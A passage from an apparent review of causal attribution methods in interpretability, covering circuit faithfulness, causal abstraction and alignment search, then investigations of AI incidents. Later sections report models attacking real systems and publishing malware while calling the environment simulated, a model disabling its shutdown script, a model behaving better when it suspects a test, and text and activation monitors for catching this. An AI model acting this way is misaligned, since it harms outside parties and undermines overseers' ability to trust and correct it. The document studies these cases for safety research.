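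A circuit's score also depends on which edges the test restores. Some tests restore every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, while others restore only the edges that the search selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 75 circuits for copying sequences in Pythia models. Restoring every outgoing edge raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, because it included many edges that weren't part of the circuit.

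Averaging can hide failures too. If the full model has a logit difference of 2 on every prompt, and the circuit has 1 on half of them and 3 on the rest, the average faithfulness is 1 even though the circuit doesn't match the model on any prompt. Averaging over circuit sizes on a linear scale also gives little weight to the small circuits that researchers most want. *Slaying the Hydra* compares two sets of circuits for subject–verb agreement. The first has some faithfulness even at the smallest sizes, while the second has none until it contains about 1% of the model's parts, and later rises above 1. The second set scores better on CPR, 1.01 to 0.94, and very slightly better on CMD. Capping faithfulness at 1 and averaging on a logarithmic scale puts the first set ahead, 0.76 to 0.59.

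Statistical tests can show whether a circuit's score is better than chance. Claudia Shi and colleagues (2024) developed tests of whether a circuit matches the model, whether the behaviour disappears without it and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Circuits built into artificial models met these standards, while published circuits in trained models met them to varying degrees. Hsu and colleagues used one of the more lenient tests, which compares a circuit with random ones. Their circuits were more faithful than at least 80% of random circuits containing up to about 60% of the model's heads. For the Mary and John task, their circuit used only 0.4% of the possible combinations of head and token position. These results make chance an unlikely explanation for the circuits' faithfulness, but beating random circuits is a much lower standard than matching the model.

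Search results also vary from run to run. Méloux and colleagues advise repeating the search on resampled prompts, which applies to gradient methods too, since their scores also vary widely between inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times under each condition and got circuits that had different edges but performed similarly. They recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which gives a more stable circuit than any single search.

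## Testing whether other explanations fit equally well

Several circuits can match the full model equally closely. To choose between them, a researcher needs a test for which they predict different results. Circuits that give the same outputs may still differ in what their parts compute, so the test usually requires a claim about the algorithm as well as a list of components. Researchers then ask whether the explanation is identifiable, meaning that the evidence and assumptions leave only one explanation of the network.

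### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The researcher maps each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network, makes the same change in both, and compares their outputs. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023).

The change is usually an interchange intervention. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the algorithm on the base with one variable set to the value it has on the source. The researcher then runs the network on the base, patching in the activations mapped to that variable from the source run. If the mapping is right, the algorithm and the network should give the same answer.

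Consider a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs a and b is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)  
h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)  
y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network answers 1 if y is above 0.5. One candidate algorithm computes p = "a or b" and q = "a and b", then answers "p and not q". Suppose p maps to h₁ and q to h₂:

| Base | Source | Swapped | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
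| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | q and h₂ | 0 | 0 (y = −1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | q and h₂ | 1 | 1 (y = 2) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | p and h₁ | 0 | 0 (y = 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | p and h₁ | 0 | 0 (y = −2) |

The answers also agree for every other choice of base, source and variable. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer / swaps tested

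Here it is 100%. A second algorithm computes r = "a and not b" and s = "b and not a", then answers "r or s". It gives the right answer on all four inputs, so ordinary runs can't rule it out, but interchange interventions can. Copying r from a run on (0, 1) into a run on (1, 0) makes both r and s zero, so the algorithm answers 0. The network's hidden values are (1, 0) on both inputs, so swapping any part of them changes nothing and the network still answers 1.

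A third algorithm adds the inputs to get n = a + b and answers 1 if n is 1. It also scores 100% on the test if n maps to h₁ and h₂ together. Interchange interventions have therefore eliminated one of the three explanations and left two.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable in an algorithm seldom corresponds neatly to a set of neurons in a trained network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task in which a network must determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the results. Earlier work could not find sets of neurons that corresponded to the two checks, but rotating the space of a layer's activations revealed the checks.

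Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains an orthogonal matrix U, which re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. It then swaps k of these coordinates between the base and the source and rotates back:

h′ = Uᵀ[(I − D) U h_base + D U h_source]

The matrix D keeps the k chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, this is an ordinary patch along one direction. Training adjusts U to make the algorithm's answer as probable as possible after each swap, and the researcher then measures accuracy on new pairs of inputs. The standard method requires a manual search over k, the size of the subspace (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, 2026). A variant called Boundless DAS learns k as well.

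*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a failed attempt to use Boundless DAS to find where two versions of a model represent the carry digit in four-digit problems. The researchers trained the search on 1,024 pairs of problems and tested it on 64 others. Swapping the supposed carry produced the right new answer on one pair in the first version (1.6%) and on eight in the second (12.5%). With scores this low, the search found no usable carry subspace in the places it examined. The model may still represent the carry, because the carry may have a nonlinear form or training may have settled on a poor rotation.

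A high score is also harder to interpret than in the XOR example, because the researcher has trained the mapping to produce it. Lin and Liu's concern that patches can activate normally dormant pathways applies here too.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues measured how many explanations of a network's behaviour could pass the tests at once. They trained networks on simple Boolean functions such as XOR, keeping them small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They examined two common strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. The other is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network using causal abstraction.

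Neither strategy led to a unique explanation. In one small network trained on XOR, the first strategy yielded 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, giving about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. Testing two candidate algorithms with the second strategy yielded 159 perfect mappings that contained nothing unnecessary.

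Redundancy explains some of this. In the "either" circuit, for example, A alone, B alone and the two together are all perfect circuits. A larger network has more ways to combine its parts, and the counts grew with network size. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the counts, perhaps because a mapping that works for one function may fail when the same neurons also have to compute another.

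The 85 circuits are not necessarily 85 mechanisms, because several may contain the same computation with different optional parts. Similarly, two interpretations may differ only in how they label the values. The two candidate algorithms are a more serious problem for explaining how the network computes XOR, because both passed the interchange intervention tests. Those tests were exhaustive, so more prompts of the same kind or a better search would not have helped.

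The numbers can't be extended to language models, which Méloux and colleagues could not search exhaustively. But a language model has many more parts, and researchers test it on a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so it would be surprising if only one explanation fit.

### Choosing between two subcircuits

Another group tried to distinguish between two subcircuits of a toy network, numbered 34 and 44. Both behaved like the full network on ordinary inputs, noisy inputs and inputs far from the training data. The group then changed individual nodes inside and outside each subcircuit, setting them to values within their normal range and well beyond it.

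| Nodes changed | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | Normal | Number 34 followed the full network slightly more closely than 44 |
| Inside the subcircuit | Extreme | Most subcircuits passed |
| Outside the subcircuit | Normal | Both subcircuits passed easily |
| Outside the subcircuit | Extreme | Every subcircuit failed |

A node outside the subcircuit passes if changing it leaves the full network's behaviour much the same, since the subcircuit is supposed to explain that behaviour without the node.

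The extreme changes were uninformative for different reasons inside and outside the subcircuits. The network used tanh, which flattens out for large inputs (tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(6) is 0.99999). The researchers suspected that very large values pushed all the subcircuits into the same flat region, where their differences disappeared. Outside the subcircuits, extreme values changed the behaviour whichever subcircuit was being tested. This could mean that the excluded nodes matter, or only that they can matter in states the network never enters.

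Only the first test separated the two candidates, and only slightly. Averaging all four results put number 34 ahead, but an average gives equal weight to tests that nearly every subcircuit passes and tests that few pass. The group also calculated four scores for each subcircuit's causal effect. Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but number 34 alone had the highest scores for completeness and independence.

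Interventions gave evidence for one explanation over the other where inputs and outputs could not, but most of them did not help distinguish the two. The useful ones set a shared node to a value it normally takes. A researcher comparing two explanations can work out in advance which interventions should affect them differently and concentrate on those.

### Mappings that can fit almost any algorithm

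In the XOR network, the "r or s" algorithm failed because the hidden layer had the same values on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose we add a third hidden unit, h₃ = a, which the output ignores. The network still computes XOR in the same way, but each input now gives the hidden layer a different set of values. A sufficiently flexible mapping can read r and s from those values. When a swap makes both r and s zero, the mapping can translate this into the hidden state (0, 0, 0), on which the network outputs 0. It can handle every other swap in a similar way, so the algorithm that failed now scores 100%, even though the mapping relies on information that the network never uses.

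Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. If the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, an algorithm for the task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are;
- no layer gives two different inputs the same activations;
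- at every layer, some set of activations produces each possible output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second condition lets the mapping recover the input from the activations and calculate any variable from that input. The third lets the mapping turn any combination of swapped variables into activations that produce the required answer. In effect, the mapping can carry out the algorithm itself and use the network only to output the result.

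The theorem guarantees that a suitable mapping exists, but it may not be possible to find it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained mappings of increasing complexity. For the task with two pairs of objects, they used a small three-layer network. With linear mappings, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the two checks are easier to find in the earlier layers, but this drop disappeared with nonlinear mappings. The most complex mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

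They then tested the Mary and John task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the name repeated in the second clause is the first or the second of the pair. Nonlinear mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. These mappings also matched it to the trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, although neither model could do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but a mapping with eight layers gave near-perfect accuracy before and after that point.

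These experiments show that a high score can come entirely from the mapping. They go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. However, a third algorithm for the paired objects, which copies the first object to an internal variable, stayed at about 50% with every mapping. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear mappings were still too small for it.

#### Restricting the mapping

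The simplest reply is to allow only linear mappings. This is partly justified because the next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use anything a weighted sum can extract. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings also rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. In some cases, a linear mapping still scored higher on the task than the model, so the mapping may have partly learned the task itself.

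Restricting the mapping also risks missing real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form. They knew of no demonstrated example of a nonlinearly represented causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers who search only with linear methods are unlikely to find one. *Perturbation* (2026) describes linear alignment search as both too flexible and too rigid, because it finds structure in untrained models and misses nonlinear structure in trained ones. Allowing more complex mappings would help find nonlinear structure but would also find more structure in untrained models.

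The same trade-off affects competitions that rank methods by accuracy. In the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, two entries extended distributed alignment search with nonlinear functions, and one of these methods scored up to 100% at its best layer. It may have found variables that a rotation would miss, or the larger mapping itself may have accounted for more of the score. Running the same method on a model with random weights would help distinguish these possibilities.

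#### Testing the mapping on new inputs

Another reply is to judge a mapping by whether it works on inputs unlike those used to train it. Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names. Testing it on new sentences with the same names revealed no problem, but accuracy was low on sentences with other names. A mapping that had found the model's own variable for the order of the names should have worked for names in general.

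Generalisation is central to Geiger, Harding and Icard's response. They accept that an unrestricted mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense, because researchers can use the mapping to control the network through the algorithm's variables. But they argue that this may explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to do that.

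When a model has to decide whether a price lies between two numbers, a mapping found on prices in one currency should still work in another, since the currency doesn't affect the comparison. In work by Jing Huang and colleagues, variables found with linear mappings helped to predict how a model would behave on changed versions of a task. This kind of evidence is much stronger than accuracy on more examples of the original task, but it still depends on which changes the researcher thinks to make.

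### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Finding several circuits doesn't always mean finding several mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by changing how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same. If a model used separate mechanisms for common and rare words, circuits found on one kind of word should work less well on the other.

Each prompt contained five tokens, a target, ten unrelated tokens and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the tokens in a prompt came from a single frequency band, and the researchers matched the four bands for word length. A fifth condition drew tokens from all four bands in proportion to their frequency in the training data. The researchers ran three ACDC searches for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

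The circuits looked specialised. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands in every model, and the circuits for rarer words often transferred better to common words than the reverse:

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy, rarer to commoner | Accuracy, commoner to rarer |
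|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

But even within a band, two searches on the largest model shared fewer than 40% of their edges. The choice of band made little difference compared with the variation between searches.

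To find out what the differing edges did, the researchers started with a core of edges found in all five conditions. They added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose in each. They defined

transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the edges' own condition

A value near 0% would indicate specialised edges, and 100% would mean that the edges helped equally everywhere. The measured values ranged from 81.4% in the smallest model to 97.0% in the largest, so edges that seemed specific to rare words were almost as useful for common ones. Edges found in only one condition gave zero accuracy by themselves, and only 1% to 2% of them were stable across the three searches.

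An edge's own condition still had a small advantage of about 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This shrank to at most 1.2 points under zero ablation and was not statistically significant under mean ablation, so the original ablation method may have caused it. Internal representations were also interchangeable between bands. In the four larger models, edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

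This result is informative only if the tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and after another, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablation showed that the two rules relied on different components. The same tests detected the difference in both structure and function.

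Circuit size probably explains why transfer was better from rarer to more common words than the reverse. In the four larger models, the circuits for rare words contained more edges, including many of those in the circuits for common words. In a smaller set of experiments on subject–verb agreement, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and transfer was better from common to rarer words in four of the five models.

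These results support Rai and colleagues' test of running each circuit on the other's prompts before treating the two as separate mechanisms. The evidence from the copying task is less conclusive about very small or fine-grained differences. The smallest advantage the transfer test could reliably detect was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The test also treated each edge as the same at every token position and did not examine features within a component.

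The findings mean that there may be fewer mechanisms than the number of different circuits suggests, but they don't make any one circuit unique. If several edges are interchangeable and a search keeps only one, it is still wrong to claim that the model needs that edge.

### Stating what the attribution assumes

Several explanations can pass the same tests, so readers need to know which assumptions led a researcher to prefer one. Papers rarely state these assumptions in one place. Lin and Liu checked 30 papers and found none with a section dedicated to them. They also counted the papers that treated a good score as if it settled a causal claim, and found 19 or 26, depending on how strictly they resolved disagreements.

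These figures are imprecise, partly because the coders read only titles and abstracts. The two coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at least in part. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The papers were not a random sample. The audit is reasonable evidence that abstracts don't disclose assumptions clearly, but it can't show how often the full papers do.

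Lin and Liu propose that every paper making a causal claim should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or association.
2. Name the strategy that supports the causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the result would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
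5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

They apply the list to the indirect object circuit. The assumptions listed would include that the circuit contains every path that matters, that patching does not activate a parallel path, and that the logit difference measures the behaviour of interest. Later researchers questioned all three, and the effect of their findings would have been clearer if the original paper had listed these assumptions.

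For distributed alignment search, the list would have to include the type of mapping allowed, because 95% accuracy with a rotation is a different result from 95% with an eight-layer network. Readers could better judge whether the assumption is reasonable if they also had the score from a model with random weights and the score on inputs that differ in a relevant way from the training examples.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate, and that some researchers regard interpretability as engineering rather than causal science. They reply that the requirement doesn't apply to papers that make no causal claims. That is fair, but engineers who use an explanation to change a model also rely on a causal claim, even if they don't state it.

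### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In response to their own results, Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it, even though others fit equally well. An engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour doesn't need to know which of two circuits is correct if both imply the same change and the change works. But thousands of equally valid explanations are unsatisfying to someone who wants to understand the network, so the paper also considers stricter criteria that fewer explanations would meet.

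The pragmatic answer is convincing when an explanation is used in situations close to those in which it has passed tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that this is rare. Researchers see only a small sample of a model's behaviour, the model may be trained further, and no one can list every example of a task such as summarising text. Explanations that agree on every test so far can give different predictions in all of these situations.

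In the XOR network, the explanations "a or b, but not both" and "a + b is exactly 1" both passed every interchange test on inputs of 0 and 1. Suppose that a is 2 and b is 0, and that any number above zero counts as true. The first explanation then predicts 1, while the second predicts 0 because the sum is 2. The hidden values are h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the network outputs y = 0, as only the second explanation predicts. A researcher who planned to use the network only on zeros and ones could have chosen either explanation.

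## Using attribution to investigate unwanted behaviour

Someone investigating why a deployed model misbehaved usually has less evidence than a researcher studying the Mary and John task. The behaviour may have happened only once, in a long transcript, and several explanations may fit it. A small study of Claude 3.5 Haiku is a useful starting point because the researchers could produce the unwanted behaviour at will and test each explanation separately.

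Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, tested a model on 129 two-choice questions, and it got all of them right. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, the model got 62 right (48.1%). A model that always withheld the right answer would have scored close to zero, and one that guessed would have scored about 50%. The score alone can't distinguish guessing from reliably answering about half the questions wrong.

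### Why the model chose the wrong answer

Goel and colleagues compared three explanations, using the answer-selecting attention heads and "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues had found in this model:

| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The harmful framing changes which answer the model treats as correct | "Correct answer" features are stronger on the wrong option | They were stronger on the right option in 93% of cases |
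| The heads select the right answer, but a later layer flips it | The heads still attend more to the right option | They often attended more to the wrong one |
| Refusal features interfere with the heads | Suppressing a refusal feature restores the heads' attention and the right answers | It restored both in most cases |

The first two tests only involved reading features and attention patterns. They are still fairly convincing, because Kamath and colleagues had already shown that moving "correct answer" features to another option changes the model's answer. But the second test rules out a late flip only where the heads attended to the wrong option.

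To find the interference, Goel and colleagues split the heads' attention scores between pairs of query and key features, as Kamath and colleagues had done. One query feature, which they called "refuse and redirect", is active in ordinary text where the model identifies harm in a request and offers an alternative. When paired with "harm detection" key features, it lowered the attention score by 3.4 standard deviations more than the average of 1,000 random pairs, but it had almost no effect when paired with "correct answer" features. The refusal feature therefore seems to steer the heads away from text that looks harmful rather than from the right answer itself.

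An invented example shows how this could produce wrong answers. Suppose a head attends only to two options, and gives the right one a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. The right option then gets 88% of its attention. If the refusal feature lowers the right option's score by 2.5 and the wrong option's by 0.3, because the right option looks more harmful, the scores become 0.5 and 0.7, and the right option's share falls to 45%.

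### What the steering result leaves open

Steering the model away from the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Changing only the query input to some middle-layer attention heads had the same result. The second experiment is more informative because it shows that the feature can act through the proposed route and doesn't need to affect the rest of the model.

The evidence for the other half of the mechanism is weaker. In the invented example, only the difference between the two scores matters, so making the right option look less harmful should work as well as making the wrong one look more harmful. In the model, strengthening "harm detection" on the wrong option restored accuracy to 81%, but weakening it on the right option did not reliably help. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may assess harm through several features spread over many layers, so suppressing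 one is not enough. They also found that the refusal feature interacted with the part of the activations that their learned features failed to reconstruct. The account is therefore incomplete, which isn't apparent from the 93% figure.

That figure also comes from the same questions that led the researchers to the feature. The write-up doesn't describe tests on new questions or equally strong steering along other features, which would show how specific the effect is. About 7% of questions stayed wrong after steering, and in about 7% of cases the "correct answer" features had favoured the wrong option. If these are the same questions, which nobody has reported, the model may have had a different reason for those errors.

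Goel and colleagues began by asking whether the model withholds answers strategically, by reasoning about the user in several steps. They showed how attention to the right answer falls, which could happen without such reasoning, but they didn't rule the reasoning out. Their result also doesn't explain where the mechanism came from. The base model, not yet trained as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements, so the assistant training either created the mechanism or extended an existing one to these questions. The researchers describe all of this work as preliminary.

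### Models that broke into real systems

The incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026 were much harder to study. Its models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to retrieve hidden data, and a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines three cases in depth. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was simulated, while publishing a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed.

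Anthropic initially reported that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. It later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from the models' stated beliefs. This left the question of whether Mythos 5's activations contained something that was missing from its written reasoning.

The investigators used two methods to read the activations. One, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, it picked up words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control, so most of the signal would have been there anyway.

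Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn an activation into a paragraph of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of the model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. Of the 234 actions for which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, 44 had an NLA description suggesting that the environment was real.

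These readings might reflect hidden doubt, or the NLA's describing network might have inferred on its own that the system was real. The network began as a copy of Mythos 5, and when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. From an activation about a payment page, the network could infer that the page was real even if Mythos 5 had never drawn that conclusion during the incident.

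Anthropic also looked for signs that the models were making excuses to continue. NLAs gave a stable signal of this in 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless. But Mythos 5 was writing an argument for continuing, so a description such as "building a justification" could simply summarise the text. In a second, unreleased research model, the signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but carried on with the task. This result is somewhat stronger because the signal did not appear reliably when the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, though ten answers are few. Anthropic calls its readings inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that Mythos 5's statements did not fully reflect its internal beliefs.

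#### Changing the transcript

The investigators based their causal claims on a different method. They edited a transcript shortly before a harmful action, ran the model from that point many times and counted how often it still took the action.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added evidence that the network was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
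| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if it came three turns earlier |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | It backed off in 100% of runs, up from 5.5% |
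| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a banner saying that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23% of runs |

The two edits for Opus 4.7 distinguish between two explanations that fit the original transcript equally well. The model might have attacked a real company because it didn't realise the company was real, or because it assumed it had permission. Adding more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while adding evidence about permission cut the attacks by two thirds. For Mythos 5, the first edit changed what the model said about its surroundings but not what it did, so its stated belief is a poor explanation of its actions.

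These are interventions on the input, so they show which information mattered but not which parts of the model used it. They can also disturb the model in unintended ways. When the research model's reasoning began with a neutral statement, it backed off in 14% of runs, up from 5.5%, so 14% is the fair baseline for the 100% result. None of the methods Anthropic lists changes activations directly.

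Anthropic places the most trust in the models' written reasoning and their answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the investigation was partly about whether the models were being honest in that reasoning and those answers. The edited transcripts seem a better basis for causal claims, partly because comparing two conditions cancels some of the errors by the AI graders that scored the results. When Anthropic relies on these graders, it has the most confidence in such comparisons.

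Investigators did not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, which was less common in newer models. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced it on a separate test, but a remedy can work without addressing the cause.

#### Better training or recognition of the test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised they were being tested.

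An earlier audit shows how intervening on activations can help with this kind of question. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said in more than 80% of them that it suspected a test. Anthropic steered the model away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Misbehaviour rose to 8% or 9% for some of these directions, although most settings gave 5% or less. Steering along random directions had no such effect.

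The experiment shows that recognising a test contributed to the perfect score, but not that the model was only pretending to behave well. Anthropic thought recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, which misbehaved about 11% of the time.

Investigators do not always have access to a model's activations. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation group METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the incident mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not run the main model involved. Henry found no mention of interpretability in either METR's or OpenAI's report.

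### Why two laboratories changed direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to specific safety problems. The team now measures progress on "proxy tasks", tests that can fail and that stand in for the real goal. It had spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, without learning what level of error would be good enough. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

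Nanda and colleagues recommend trying the simplest method first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing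 it down, which makes their written reasoning less useful for monitoring. Another is that a growing number of incidents need explaining. The team still does basic research.

Some critics think this shift gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers judge interpretability only by whether it beats methods that ignore a model's internals, the field will keep work that meets that standard rather than work that produces understanding. It gives NLAs as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objects that researchers can seldom predict how a major discovery will be useful. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights and think some of the field should pursue it, but they claim that too many researchers already prefer it.

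The harmful-framing study is a good reason to continue with decomposition. Goel and colleagues could test a specific interaction between refusal and harm only because earlier researchers had built a dictionary of features and a way to split attention scores between them. Steering along a known contrast, such as test versus real situation, works only if the investigator has already thought of the right contrast. Full decomposition is still a long way off, but the study also shows that partial decomposition can be enough to explain a narrow behaviour.

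### How much isolation each use requires

**Monitoring** needs the least causal evidence, because an activation that reliably accompanies a dangerous behaviour can trigger an alarm even if it doesn't help cause the behaviour. In the earlier example of two activations that always agree, a monitor could read the one the model doesn't use and would work until the two stopped agreeing, so the main need is to test it under conditions that might break the association. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of safety research, describes a production system that uses a probe to screen all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second stage. It also reports a Google DeepMind study in which standard probes trained on short texts missed 99% of attacks in long ones.

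A monitor that reads activations is most useful if it makes different mistakes from one that reads text. For example, a text monitor that misses 20% of incidents and an activation monitor that misses 50% will together miss 10% if their errors are independent, but 20% if the activation monitor catches only what the text monitor already catches. One of Anthropic's text monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Hiding that reasoning from the monitor raised the figure to about 50%, so a new activation monitor should have to do better than this simpler fix.

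**Repair** requires an intervention that works on new cases and leaves other behaviour intact. The intervention doesn't have to act on the part that caused the problem, as the research on editing facts showed. Finding out what else it changes is harder. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature makes Claude 3.5 Haiku more accurate, but also more willing to help someone who has stated a harmful purpose. Goel and colleagues found signs that similar interactions help stop the model from diagnosing a user's symptoms or writing a fake invoice, so anyone who wanted to suppress the feature permanently would have to check those cases too.

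**A causal account of an incident** requires the most isolation, because it has to explain what happened in one particular run and rule out other explanations. The claim that Mythos 5 privately recognised the internet as real and carried on regardless has two parts. The NLA readings provide only correlational evidence about the first. To test the second, investigators could leave the transcript unchanged and strengthen or weaken the supposed "real" direction at the 44 actions where the NLA detected it, keeping the activations within their normal range. They would have to repeat the experiment with other directions of equal strength and run each version many times, since the model's choices vary from run to run. If weakening the direction made no difference but strengthening it made the model stop, the original signal was probably too weak to influence its decisions. If neither made a difference,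 the model may have represented the information without using it, or the direction may never have represented it. To distinguish between these, the investigators would need a case in which changing that direction does alter the model's behaviour.
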